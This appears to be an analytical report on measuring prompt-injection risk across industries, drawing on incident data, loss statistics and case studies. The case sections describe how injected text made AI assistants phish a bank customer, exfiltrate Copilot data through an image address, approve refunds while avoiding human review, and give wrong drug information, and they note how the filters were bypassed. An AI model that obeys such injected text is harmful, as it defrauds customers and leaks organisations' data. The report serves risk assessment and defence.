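Strong defences and few attackers both result in 100 successful attacks here, so the losses are equal if the average harm is the same. But if the well-defended organisations dropped their defences and the success rate rose to 5%, there would be 50,000 successful attacks. The defence effect therefore justifies continuing to pay for defences, but gives little reason to expect large losses from deployments that already have them. An insurer needs the figure of 100 to estimate losses under current defences, and a company considering removing its filters needs the figure of 50,000 to judge the added risk.

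Logs of blocked attempts would help show whether defences are strong or attackers are few. Investigators could also set up decoy assistants with invented records and no special defences, and count the attacks on them. A low count would support the view that practitioners overrate prompt injection, though skilled attackers might recognise a decoy. To measure reporting, investigators could search the full logs of randomly chosen deployments for successful attacks and check how many had reached a public database.

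All of these data would need to be broken down by industry, because the explanation may differ between industries. Banks might have few records because their defences are strong, and shops because their reporting is poor. Even if the counts were equal, the risk would differ greatly.

Limiting what a deployed model can access or do also reduces the number of publicly recorded incidents. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth, quoted by ReversingLabs, says that if a fooled agent can reach only one record instead of the whole database, what would have been a breach becomes a log entry. An industry that restricts its assistants this way would have few recorded harms even if injections often succeeded, so the low number would be good evidence about impact but poor evidence about attack difficulty.

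New laws may improve reporting, but not necessarily for this kind of attack. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* (Constantin, 2026) describes this duty as "aimed elsewhere". For example, a bank that gives its own assistant too many permissions could suffer a serious injection even if no manufacturer has a flaw to report.

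### Counting attacks as they arrive

An analyst can avoid relying on victims' reports by examining the text that deployments receive. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did this for hiring and found hidden injections in about 1% of real résumés. At that rate, an employer that receives 10,000 résumés a year gets about 100 attempts, though none may appear in a public database. Examining résumés also lets the analyst calculate an attack rate, because the total number of résumés is known. Incident databases lack such a total.

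Estimating how many of those attempts succeeded is harder. At the success rates that Mu and colleagues measured on GPT-4o Mini, 100 attempts could improve from about 7 to 98 ratings, depending on the kind of hidden text. The employer would then have to check which of those changes affected an interview or a job offer.

Researchers could count attempts in the same way in patients' messages, customers' emails or suppliers' invoices, but they would need large samples where attacks are rare. If one message in 10,000 contains an injection, they would have to examine about 30,000 messages to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and many more to compare two industries with any precision.

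At that scale, researchers would have to rely on software, which makes mistakes. Suppose a detector catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary messages. If 100 of a million messages were injections, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 1,000, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. If lawyers' letters set off false alarms more often than shoppers' questions, law firms would appear to face more attacks than shops. People therefore need to check a sample of the flagged messages in each industry, and a sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many injections the detector missed.

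A researcher could search a large sample of public web pages for injected text, then weight each page by how often agents visit it, because agents may never open some of the malicious ones. To compare industries, the researcher would also need to know whose agents visited, since a page about medicines might attract far more shopping assistants than hospital systems.

### Vendors' figures by industry

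Security companies can see attacks on many customers, so they could in principle compare industries. The Russian company Cross Technologies has published such figures, but without the information needed to check them. In CNews' *«Кросс технолоджис»: промпт-инъекции составляют более 40% атак на ИИ-модели*, experts from the company and from Infera Security name finance, IT, medicine, manufacturing and retail as the most frequent targets of attacks on AI models. They say up to 90% of these attacks "will be" aimed at the five industries, so the figure is a forecast.

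The company's specialists also estimate that up to 30% of prompt injection incidents hit human resources departments, according to CNews' *«Кросстех»: HR-департаменты все чаще становятся жертвами атак типа prompt injection*. This is only an upper limit, so the real share could be much lower. Human resources departments exist in every industry, so this figure can't be added to the other or compared with it. The company doesn't give a sample size, a method or the number of customers it monitors for either figure.

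Even an accurate share of attacks wouldn't show how risky an industry's deployments are. If the five industries ran 90% of all AI deployments and received 90% of the attacks, each of their deployments would face as many attacks, on average, as a deployment in any other industry. If they ran only 60% of deployments, each would face six times as many. A security company's customers may also not be representative. If most of them are banks, the company will see many attacks on banks whether or not attackers prefer banks.

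Cross Technologies and Infera Security also say that prompt injection accounts for over 40% of attacks on AI models, whereas it would miss the top ten in OWASP's incident data. Both findings could be right if the companies counted blocked attempts, which would fit OWASP's explanation that defences stop most attacks. The findings would conflict if the companies counted successful attacks, but we can't tell which they counted without knowing their method.

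An analyst should therefore leave these percentages out of a ranking unless the companies supply the number of deployments monitored in each industry, the monitoring period, the definition of an attack, and separate counts of attempts and successes. The analyst could then calculate attacks per deployment and use that rate instead of the percentages.

### When industries report at different rates

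A database can rank industries in the wrong order, even if every incident is classified correctly, when some industries report a larger share of their incidents than others. The example below compares two invented industries over one year and assumes at most one incident per deployment.

| | Industry A | Industry B |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 1,000 | 200 |
| Share with an incident | 2% | 5% |
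| True number of incidents | 20 | 10 |
| Share of incidents reported | 10% | 60% |
| Incidents in the database | 2 | 6 |
| Database incidents per 100 deployments | 0.2 | 3 |

The database has three times as many incidents for industry B as for industry A, although A actually had twice as many as B. Dividing by the number of deployments ranks the industries correctly in this case, since a deployment in B is more likely to suffer an incident. But the rate calculated from the database is 15 times as high in B as in A, while the true rate is only 2.5 times as high.

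If the analyst knows the reporting rates, the correction is simple:

$$\text{estimated incidents} = \frac{\text{recorded incidents}}{\text{reporting rate}}$$

This gives 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20 incidents for A and 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10 for B. These estimates are very sensitive to the assumed reporting rates. If the analyst wrongly believed that A reported 30% of its incidents, A's estimate would fall to about 7, and B would again appear to have more.

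Chance also matters when the numbers are this small. In another year with the same underlying risk, A might easily have zero or five recorded incidents. Even if the reporting rates are correct, a 95% confidence interval for the expected number of incidents would run from about 2 to 72 for A and from about 4 to 22 for B, so the records alone couldn't establish which industry had more.

One way to estimate a reporting rate is to compare two lists of incidents. Suppose an insurer knows of five incidents in industry B, and the public database contains three of them, or 60%. If the database contains the same share of all incidents in the industry, its six records imply a total of ten.

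This works only if appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear on the other. But a large theft is more likely than a small one to lead to both an insurance claim and a news story. The extra overlap would make reporting look more complete than it is, so the estimated total would be too low.

Industry A has only two public records, which are too few for this method. Investigators could instead audit a random sample of deployments, whether or not their owners had reported anything. If 2% of deployments had had an incident, investigators would have to audit 500 to find about ten incidents, and they would still miss any attack that left no evidence in the logs.

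## Case reports: how an attack reaches harm in a particular business

Incident records rarely show how an attacker's text led to harm. A case report follows one attack through one deployment, so it can show which input the attacker used and which permission made the harm possible.

The table traces four cases through the same six steps. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test by their security company, Blue41, of the assistant at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains a flaw his team at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works across Microsoft's office software. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) is Amazon's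 account of an attack on its coding assistant. Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026) includes a test of an unnamed online pharmacy. Blue41, Aim and Kroll sell security products or testing, so they benefit if such attacks look dangerous, whereas AWS has reason to play down its own incident.

| Step | Bunq's banking assistant | Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Amazon Q | Pharmacy assistant |
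|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Description on a €0.02 bank transfer | Email from outside the company | Code in an official update | Question typed by the tester |
| Data reached | The customer's transactions and account details | Emails, files and chats the employee could open | Developer's files and cloud resources (the intended target) | Drug fact sheets |
| Authority used | Replying in the bank's app | Showing an image in a reply | Running commands (intended) | Replying to the user |
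| Human check | Only the customer, who was the target | None | None that stopped the release | None reported |
| Harm | Phishing message, in a test | Leak of confidential data, in a test | None; the attacker's code would have deleted data | Wrong drug information, in a test |
| Repair | Changes that Blue41 and Bunq checked together | Microsoft changed its servers | New credentials and a new version | Not reported |

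### An assistant that only talks

In the Bunq test, the attacker sent a customer two cents and put instructions in the transfer description. Nothing happened until the customer asked the assistant about recent transactions. The application then added the description to the model's context, and the assistant replied with a fake request from the bank to confirm the customer's identity. The request appeared in the bank's own app and could mention real transactions, which would make it more convincing than most phishing emails.

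The demonstration ended there. A real customer would still have had to fall for the request, and Vissers and Van hamme don't report how often the injection worked.

The case shows a gap in the earlier measure of exposure, which counts a deployment only if it can change, send or spend something without approval. That measure would leave out a banking assistant that only answers its own customer's questions, even though the assistant could help a thief get that customer's password. Analysts should therefore also count assistants that speak to customers on a firm's behalf, at least where customers are likely to act on the answers.

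The attack is also cheap to repeat. Sending two cents to each of 100,000 customers would cost €2,000, though the attacker would need their account numbers and a bank account that the police couldn't easily trace.

Bunq already had filters. According to Vissers and Van hamme, a filter caught an obvious injection with high confidence, but a more carefully written one looked much like ordinary transaction data. One fix they discussed with Bunq was to stop giving the model payment descriptions it doesn't need. The assistant can add up a month's spending without them, but it needs them to tell a customer what a payment was for, so the bank can't completely block attacks through descriptions.

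### A way out through a picture

In EchoLeak, the attacker only had to email an employee. If the employee later asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, the attacker's instructions entered Copilot's context alongside the employee's files and messages. Ravia calls the attack *zero-click* because the employee didn't have to click on anything.

Copilot had no permission to send emails, so the attacker needed another way to get the data out. Copilot's answers could include images, which a browser loads by contacting a web address. The attacker's instructions made Copilot write an image address that contained confidential data. When the browser tried to load the image, it sent the data to the attacker.

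Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace how each of Microsoft's three safeguards along this route failed. A classifier didn't recognise the email as an injection. A filter that removed outside links missed links written in some formats. A list of approved sites for images included a Microsoft service that would fetch content from other sites.

The attack needed access to private data, text supplied by an attacker and a way to send the data out. Willison calls this combination a "lethal trifecta", and Natanzi and Tang consider much the same combination most urgent. An analyst who asked only whether Copilot could send messages would have missed how the data could get out.

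Reddy and Gujral report that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, and Ravia says that no setting available to their administrators would have prevented the attack. A bank and a hospital that both used Copilot were therefore probably about equally easy to attack this way, and their risk differed mostly because of what their employees could open.

Aim reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025, Microsoft deployed a full fix in May, and the details became public in June. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, by which they mean that researchers broke a live product. Microsoft found no evidence that criminals had used the flaw, so an analyst should count it as a vulnerability rather than a successful attack.

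Even with this much detail, experts disagreed about how serious the flaw was. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public vulnerability record, lists two CVSS version 3.1 scores: 9.3 (Critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (High) from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both sets of assessors rated attack difficulty and confidentiality the same way. But Microsoft judged that the attack reached beyond the flawed system and slightly affected integrity, while the database's assessors judged that it did neither.

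Under the CVSS formula, the disagreement about reach accounts for 1.1 of the 1.8 points. The disagreement is over whether Copilot and the data it searches are one system or two, a question that arises for almost any assistant with access to company files. If two assessors can differ this much about one flaw, a gap of a point or two between a bank's deployment and a hospital's may only reflect who did the scoring.

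### Instructions in an official update

The attack on Amazon Q started at the software's supplier. A credential in Amazon's build system had broader permissions than it needed, and the attacker used it to add code to the assistant's public repository. Amazon's release process automatically included the code in version 1.84.0 of the extension. According to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*, the extension had nearly a million installs.

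JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) explains that the added code prompted the assistant for commands to wipe the developer's computer and cloud resources. AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the code from running. According to SC Media, a security news site, the attacker claimed to have made the code defective on purpose, as a warning.

On either account, none of Amazon's defences prevented the damage. But *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, says that "safeguards" did. An analyst who relied on that entry would wrongly credit Amazon's defences.

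The case is also weak evidence about how easily injections work on coding assistants, because someone who can add code to an official update can delete files directly, without using a model.

### Who decides when a person checks

A later flaw in the same product is more typical of the risk to software companies. According to AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), Amazon Q could run certain commands without asking for confirmation if a developer opened a malicious file in a chat session. These included commands for finding and searching files, which may have seemed too harmless to need approval.

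In another of Kroll's tests, a retailer let customers request refunds by uploading a picture of a receipt. An AI agent compared the receipt with the sales records, then either paid the refund or sent the claim to an employee. The testers got the agent to approve a refund immediately by adding text to the image. Because the agent also decided which claims an employee would see, the attack avoided human review. A fixed rule in ordinary software, such as sending every refund above €50 to an employee, would have been harder to bypass.

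### Whose conversation the attacker controls

The pharmacy's assistant used a collection of drug fact sheets to answer questions about medicines, and a filter screened each question for signs of an attack. Kroll's testers got past the filter and made the assistant give inaccurate information about drugs.

The wrong answer went to the tester who had typed the attack. To harm somebody else, an attacker would have to get text into another patient's conversation, and Kroll doesn't describe a way to do that. The test is therefore evidence about the filter, but only weak evidence about the danger to patients.

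The refund attack needed only one conversation because the attacker would receive the money. Direct injection matters most where users can gain something by fooling an assistant. Kroll also assessed a telephone assistant that verified callers by asking about their past transactions and could then reset their passwords. A caller who got it to reveal an account's transactions could use them to pass verification. Kroll presents this as possible but doesn't report having done it.

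### A breach that bypassed the model

In February 2026, the security start-up CodeWall used an AI agent to break into Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey. The agent got in without manipulating Lilli's model.

According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent found public documentation for more than 200 API endpoints, the addresses through which programs communicate with the platform. Twenty-two of them required no login, and one was vulnerable to SQL injection. Within two hours, the agent could read and change the database. CodeWall's founder told The Stack, a technology news site, that the AI usage cost \$20.

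CodeWall, which was looking for customers, says the agent had access to 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files. A person close to McKinsey disputed part of this in the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, saying the firm stored the files themselves elsewhere and they were never at risk. In its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability but said an investigation had found no evidence that anyone accessed client data. CodeWall's figures therefore show, at most, what an attacker could have taken.

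An analyst can decide whether such a case belongs in a comparison of attacks on LLMs by asking whether the attack would have worked with ordinary search software in place of the model. CodeWall's attack would still have worked, but the attacks on Bunq and Copilot would have failed, because search software doesn't follow instructions in a payment description or an email.

The model did increase the damage an attacker could do after getting in. Lilli's system prompts were in the same database, and CodeWall says an attacker could have rewritten them, changing the advice that Lilli gave to tens of thousands of consultants. D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, therefore describes the entry as an ordinary application security problem and the potential damage as specific to AI. An analyst should likewise use the breach to assess the impact of attacks on a company's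 AI platform, but not the difficulty of prompt injection.

Published labels don't reliably reflect this distinction. A legal commentary on Mondaq describes SQL injection but calls the flaws "prompt injection vulnerabilities". The OECD's *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026) files the breach under digital security and IT hosting, so a search for incidents in consulting would miss it. AI Incident Database's *McKinsey & Company* names the firm as the system's deployer, so an analyst can work out the industry.

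### What cases add to a score

Cases are most useful for finding input channels that a business can't close without giving up part of its service. The table lists examples from the cases and earlier sections. The last column contains untested suggestions for limiting the harm.

| Business | Outsiders' text it has to accept | What it can still restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Payment references | When the model sees them, and which links it may show |
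| Clinic | Patients' messages | Which records the assistant can open while reading one |
| Employer | Résumés | Whether the model can reject an applicant by itself |
| Shop | Pictures of receipts | The largest refund the agent can approve |
| Law firm | Contracts from the other side | Access to other clients' files |
| Software company | Code and documentation from outside | Which commands run without approval |

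In the exposure formula, *u* is the share of deployments that read untrusted content. For CV screening, *u* is close to 100% whatever the employer does, so an analyst can estimate it from the activity alone. A bank has more control over *u*, because an assistant that explains mortgage rates doesn't need to read payment references.

The share that can act without approval, *a*, is harder to estimate because harmful permissions are easy to overlook. The attack on Bunq's assistant needed only its ability to reply, and the attack on Copilot needed only its ability to show a picture. The owners of both systems might reasonably have said no if a survey had asked whether their AI "takes actions". A better survey would ask what the assistant can display, to whom, and whether displaying it contacts an outside server.

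### Why cases can't show how often attacks happen

CodeWall's founder told The Stack that he had prompted a model to pick high-profile organisations with public rules for reporting security flaws. McKinsey became a case because it met both criteria, so its selection is not evidence that consulting firms are easier to attack than accountancy or architecture firms.

Publication adds another bias, because a company that sells security testing has little reason to write about the systems it failed to break. Suppose testers attack 100 banks and break into ten, then attack ten hospitals and break into five. If they publish only their successes, readers will see twice as many cases from banks, although attacks on hospitals succeeded five times as often.

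The affected business may also prefer not to disclose an attack. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* broke the Amazon Q story and quoted the attacker's reasons for the attack. The attacker reportedly wanted to see whether Amazon would admit the problem, and McLaughlin, a reporter for The Information, judged that it had failed to do so. A thief who had quietly stolen data would have had no reason to contact a journalist.

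Testing companies could provide better evidence from work they have already done. Kroll completed more than 100 assessments of systems with generative AI in 2025 and says they "frequently" revealed prompt injection flaws, but it gives no number. If Kroll published how many systems it tested in each industry, how long it spent on each system and how many it broke, an analyst could compare success rates across industries. Kroll's customers may not be typical of their industries, though.

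## Estimating impact by industry: loss records, official assessments and expert judgement

Case reports show how an attacker's text leads to harm, but ranking industries also requires estimating the size of the harm. Researchers, insurers and governments have compared industries' losses from cyberattacks for years. Few of those losses came from attacks on LLMs, so an analyst has to work out how much of the data applies to such attacks.

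### Harms with and without a price

An attack can cost money, injure people, expose private information, interrupt a service, create legal liability or harm third parties. If a clinic's patient-message assistant leaked a patient's HIV diagnosis, the clinic would pay for an investigation and perhaps a fine. The patient might lose their job, but that loss wouldn't appear in the clinic's accounts.

| Harm | What an organisation can price | What the price leaves out |
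|---|---|---|
| Money | Stolen funds, refunds paid to thieves | Little, if somebody notices the theft |
| Interrupted service | Lost sales, overtime | Harm to people who needed the service |
| Privacy | Notifying victims, monitoring their credit | Distress and discrimination |
| Legal liability | Fines, settlements, lawyers' fees | Harm that nobody sues over |
| Injury | Treatment, compensation | Pain, disability and death |
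| Harm to third parties | Claims they win | Everything else they lose |

The rows overlap. If a hospital compensates an injured patient, an analyst who adds the settlement to a separate monetary value for the injury counts part of the harm twice.

Courts and government agencies put money values on injuries and deaths, but a ranking of industries can depend on which value the analyst uses. Suppose a successful attack causes an average financial loss of \$50,000 at a bank and \$10,000 at a hospital, but one in 200 successful attacks on the hospital also kills a patient. The hospital's average harm is higher only if the analyst values a life at more than \$8 million. Two analysts could agree on every fact and still rank the industries differently, so it is better to report the numbers of deaths and injuries alongside the financial losses.

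### IBM's breach costs

The best-known cost figures come from an annual study that the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts for IBM. The latest sample was 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, and healthcare had the highest average cost of the 17 industries, at \$6.64 million (IBM, *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled*, 2026). The table adds figures from Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *The Average Cost of a Data Breach Rises to \$5 Million*.

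| Industry | Average cost of a breach |
|---|---|
| Healthcare | \$6.64 million |
| Financial services | \$6.29 million |
| Industrial | \$5.5 million |
| Technology | \$5.5 million |
| Entertainment | \$5.4 million |
| Energy | \$5.2 million |
| All industries | \$4.99 million |

IBM's healthcare summary puts the industry 25% above the global average, but healthcare's \$6.64 million is 33% above the global average of \$4.99 million. The 25% is how far the global average is below healthcare's.

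Ponemon's researchers interviewed more than 3,550 security and business leaders, according to Claims Journal's *Cost of a Data Breach Reaches Record \$5 Million on Average* (2026). IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) explains the method in the previous edition. Interviewees estimated costs by marking a position on a number line, and the researchers sorted the costs into four groups:

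- detecting and investigating the breach
- notifying victims and regulators
- responding afterwards, including legal costs, fines and help for victims
- lost business, including downtime and departing customers.

All four categories cover costs to the organisation, so a patient's distress counts only if it costs the hospital money. There is no category for deaths, although Security Management's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* (2025) quotes a warning in the same edition that some attacks on AI models could endanger lives, for example in medical diagnosis.

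The samples for single industries are small. The 600 organisations in the 2025 edition included about 12 hospitals and clinics (2%) and about 84 financial firms (14%). IBM cautions that the sampling wasn't scientific, so margins of error don't apply, and that the sample probably favours organisations with mature security programmes.

Even a random sample of that size would be too small to show which of the top two industries has the higher average cost. If costs within each industry had a standard deviation of \$3 million, the difference between the averages of 12 hospitals and 84 financial firms would have a standard error of about \$930,000, more than twice healthcare's 2026 lead of \$350,000. The researchers also recruit different organisations each year, which may explain part of the 11% fall in healthcare's average and the 13% rise in finance's.

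### What the study found about attacks on AI

IBM reports that one in four malicious breaches were "AI-enabled" and that these cost \$6 million on average. The attackers used AI, mostly for deepfake impersonation and malware, so these breaches fall outside a comparison of attacks on language models. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) mistakenly gives the \$6 million as the average for all breaches. It also reports that 62% of the AI-enabled attacks hit finance and energy, but IBM's 62% covers all critical infrastructure sectors, with the highest concentration in those two.

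There is a separate figure for attacks *on* AI. According to Baker Donelson, breaches of AI systems, their training data or their infrastructure made up 21% of the total, up from 13% a year earlier. The study includes only organisations that suffered a breach, so the 21% is not the share of all companies that have had an AI breach.

In IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), the costliest types of attack were model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's outputs, at an average of \$6.07 million, and prompt injection, at \$5.89 million. These averages are the closest thing to a market price for the attacks in this comparison, but they rest on few cases. The 21% amounts to about 126 organisations, and even if a quarter of those had suffered prompt injection, there would be only about two in each industry.

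Many of the breaches had little to do with the model's behaviour. The most common causes were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). CodeWall's entry into McKinsey's Lilli through an unprotected endpoint would fit that description.

The average also leaves out nearly all small attacks. The 2026 study covered breaches of 2,590 to 115,380 records, so it excludes attacks such as tricking a refund agent into paying out \$200. The \$5.89 million is therefore the average cost of injections that led to substantial data breaches, while the risk formula requires the average over all successful injections. If one successful injection in 1,000 led to such a breach and the rest cost \$500 each, the average harm would be about \$6,400. Using \$5.89 million instead would overstate the risk by a factor of more than 900.

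The mismatch is even larger for the industry averages. In healthcare, 21% of breaches came from human error and 20% from IT failure, according to IBM, and the malicious attacks included ordinary phishing. The average cost of a hospital breach also reflects the records held across the hospital's whole computer system, none of which the clinic's opening-hours bot can reach.

### Looking at the whole distribution

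The study's upper limit also excludes the largest breaches, which may account for much of an industry's loss. The *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), from the research firm Cyentia Institute, takes a broader approach, drawing on a database of over 150,000 security incidents compiled from breach disclosures, company filings, lawsuits and other public sources. The median loss has risen from \$190,000 to almost \$3 million in 15 years, and the more extreme losses have reached \$32 million.

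These two figures allow a rough estimate of the mean. Analysts often assume that losses follow a *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Then

$$\text{mean} = \text{median} \times e^{\sigma^2/2}$$

If one loss in 20 exceeds \$32 million and the median is \$3 million, σ is about 1.44 and the mean is about \$8.4 million. Roughly three-quarters of incidents would cost less than the mean, and the most expensive 5% would account for about 42% of all losses.

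The spread of losses can matter more than the typical loss when comparing industries. If two industries had the same median loss of \$1 million, but σ was 1 in the first and 2 in the second, their mean losses would be \$1.6 million and \$7.4 million. Comparing medians would not reveal this difference, and comparing means from small samples could easily miss the rare losses that cause it. An analyst should therefore report at least a median and a high percentile for each industry.

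Cyentia also estimates how likely a typical firm is to have at least one incident in a year. The figure is 11.2% in manufacturing, 10.9% in the public sector, 9.1% in healthcare, 8.4% in information, 7.3% in retail, 6.8% in finance, 4.5% in utilities and 4.1% in entertainment. This order differs from IBM's ranking by cost, in which finance comes second.

Cyentia's incident frequencies and IBM's breach costs cover different kinds of events. Cyentia's incidents include defaced websites and system failures, whereas IBM's costs apply only to breaches of a few thousand records or more. Multiplying the two studies' figures gives about \$604,000 a year for a healthcare organisation and \$428,000 for a financial one, but because of this mismatch, these are not reliable estimates of expected yearly loss.

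Company size also complicates the comparison. Cyentia Institute counts more than 1,000 times as many incidents per firm among companies with revenue above \$100 billion as among those with revenue below \$10 million, while the probabilities for the industries above differ by less than a factor of three. If one industry's sample contains mostly very large firms and another's mostly small ones, a difference between the industries may reflect company size instead.

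Public records also have the reporting problem described earlier. Cyentia attributes the public sector's high incident count partly to stricter disclosure rules, and large losses are probably more likely than small ones to appear in court records or company filings.

Insurance claims include some losses that never become public, because policyholders have a reason to report them to insurers. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) counts what insurers have paid on closed claims and set aside for open ones. It measures insurable loss, so it omits harm that no policy covers. If insurers recorded the attack route for each claim, such data could eventually give a distribution of losses from prompt injection in each industry.

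### Three ways of comparing sectors

Governments and rating agencies compare sectors without complete loss data. Their methods cover cyberattacks or AI risks in general, but each involves choices that anyone ranking sectors by LLM risk would also have to make.

A 2023 executive order led the US agencies responsible for critical infrastructure to assess AI risks in their sectors. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges DHS to Update AI Risk Assessment Guidance, Template* reports that the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, checked the assessments for six things, including a documented method, lists of AI uses and potential risks, and an evaluation of how serious each risk was. According to FedScoop's *DHS needs to beef up government's AI risk assessments, watchdog says*, 16 of the 17 assessments considered potential risks, but none measured both the magnitude of harm and its probability.

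The agencies had only 90 days for their first assessments, and GAO official Dave Hinchman explained in a podcast that the guidance from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) didn't require the six elements. Without a level of risk, no agency could fully match its protections to its risks, and nobody could use the assessments to decide whether water or banking was at greater risk. The assessments were still useful as lists of dangers. Reed's *Inside the DHS's AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure* describes how the government's cybersecurity agency analysed them together and how DHS based advice for infrastructure operators on that analysis.

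ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, compares sectors in *NIS360* (2026) by rating their *criticality* (importance to the economy and daily life) and *maturity*. It bases maturity on legislation, companies' preparedness, the authorities' capacity and the sector's structures for cooperation. The ratings draw on surveys of organisations and their supervisors, and on EU-level data.

Sectors fall into a "risk zone" when their maturity is low relative to their criticality. ComplexDiscovery's *Europe's critical sectors are maturing* lists the seven in the 2026 edition, which do not include finance, as health, railways, maritime transport, ICT service management, space, public administration, and drinking and waste water.

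The risk zone shows where protection lags behind importance, not where losses will be greatest. On a hypothetical ten-point scale, a banking sector that scores 9 for both criticality and maturity would be outside the zone, while a water sector that scores 6 for criticality and 4 for maturity would be inside it. A successful attack on the banks might still do far more damage. The comparison is therefore much more useful to a government deciding which sector needs help than to an insurer estimating claims.

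The November 2024 cyber heat map from Moody's, a credit rating agency, gives exposure 60% of the weight and mitigation 40% (Moody's Ratings, 2024). Exposure combines a sector's systemic role and how digitised it is. Mitigation consists of its network perimeter protection, security practices and governance of cyber risk. The map covers 71 sectors worldwide, according to CyberScoop. Mobile Europe's *Moody's annual cyber heat map puts telecoms at Very High Risk* reports that telecoms, airlines and power generation moved into the "Very High" category.

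Systemic role is a useful input because it accounts for harm to third parties, which IBM's cost figures mostly omit. Moody's warns that it rates sectors, not individual debt issuers, so a well-defended airline can face less risk than its sector as a whole.

| | US sector assessments | ENISA's NIS360 | Moody's heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | AI uses, potential risks, protections | Criticality and four parts of maturity | Exposure (60%) and mitigation (40%) |
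| Who judged | The agency responsible for each sector | ENISA, using surveys and EU data | Moody's analysts |
| Scale | No measured level of risk | Criticality against maturity, with a risk zone | Risk categories up to Very High |
| What was ranked | Nothing across sectors | 22 sectors and subsectors | 71 sectors |

Unlike the US agencies, ENISA and Moody's each used one method for every sector. But neither method covers who can send text to a sector's LLMs or what those LLMs are allowed to do. An analyst could use ENISA's criticality ratings or Moody's assessments of each sector's systemic role as evidence about impact, but would need other evidence for attack difficulty. The overall ratings also include judgements about firewalls and legislation that may have little bearing on prompt injection.

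### What 87% of leaders were asked

Expert surveys can fill gaps in loss data if the questions are precise. The meaning of an answer can easily shift, as a widely quoted figure on AI vulnerabilities shows. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of 804 leaders in 92 countries, including 316 chief information security officers, according to AllMind's *Cybersecurity risk will accelerate this year, fueled in part by AI* (2026).

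The survey's respondents said whether each of several cyber risks had increased, decreased or stayed the same over the past year. For AI vulnerabilities, 87% said the risk had increased, compared with 77% for fraud and phishing.

The World Economic Forum writes in its report that 87% of respondents identified AI-related vulnerabilities as the "fastest-growing" cyber risk, but the survey didn't ask them to choose the fastest. A respondent who thought fraud had tripled and AI vulnerabilities had risen slightly would count towards the percentages reporting a rise in each. The Forum also writes in its press release, *Cyber Fraud Among Biggest Most Pervasive Global Threats* (2026), that 87% "experienced" rising AI-related vulnerabilities, although the question asked what they thought had happened to the risk.

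So the survey shows only that more respondents saw an increase in AI vulnerabilities than in any other risk on the list. It doesn't measure how large the risk or the increase is. Breaking the answers down by industry wouldn't show this either, because an industry where the risk doubled from almost nothing would look the same as one where it doubled from a high level. OWASP's practitioners at least had to rank risks against each other.

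A better question would describe one event in one deployment and ask for amounts. For example, an attacker gets a hospital's assistant to change 100 patients' telephone numbers, and the hospital discovers this after a week. Experts would estimate the cost that the event has an even chance of exceeding and the cost that it has a one-in-20 chance of exceeding. The mean can be calculated from those two answers with the lognormal formula. The experts would estimate injuries separately. Researchers could also ask them about past incidents with known losses to check whether their ranges are too narrow, since narrow ranges would understate the rare, expensive cases.

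### When many firms lose at once

Shared software doesn't change how an industry's expected losses add up, but it can make the worst year much worse. If 1,000 shops each have a 1% chance a year of an attack that costs \$100,000, their expected total loss is \$1 million a year. Both columns below have that total, but in the second column half of each shop's risk comes from a flaw in an assistant that they all use.

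| | Independent attacks | Half the risk from a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | \$1 million | \$1 million |
| Typical year | About 10 shops hit | About 5 shops hit |
| Loss in about one year in 200 | Just under \$2 million | \$100 million |

An insurer that treated the shops as independent would therefore hold about a fiftieth of the money it needed for the bad year. In most years it would not see this shortfall in its records, because the shared flaw would make losses look lower than expected.

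Much weaker links matter too. If each firm's yearly loss has standard deviation *s*, and the losses of any two firms have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the total for *n* firms is

$$s\sqrt{n\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}$$

For 1,000 firms, a correlation of only 0.01 makes this 3.3 times as large as it would be for independent losses.

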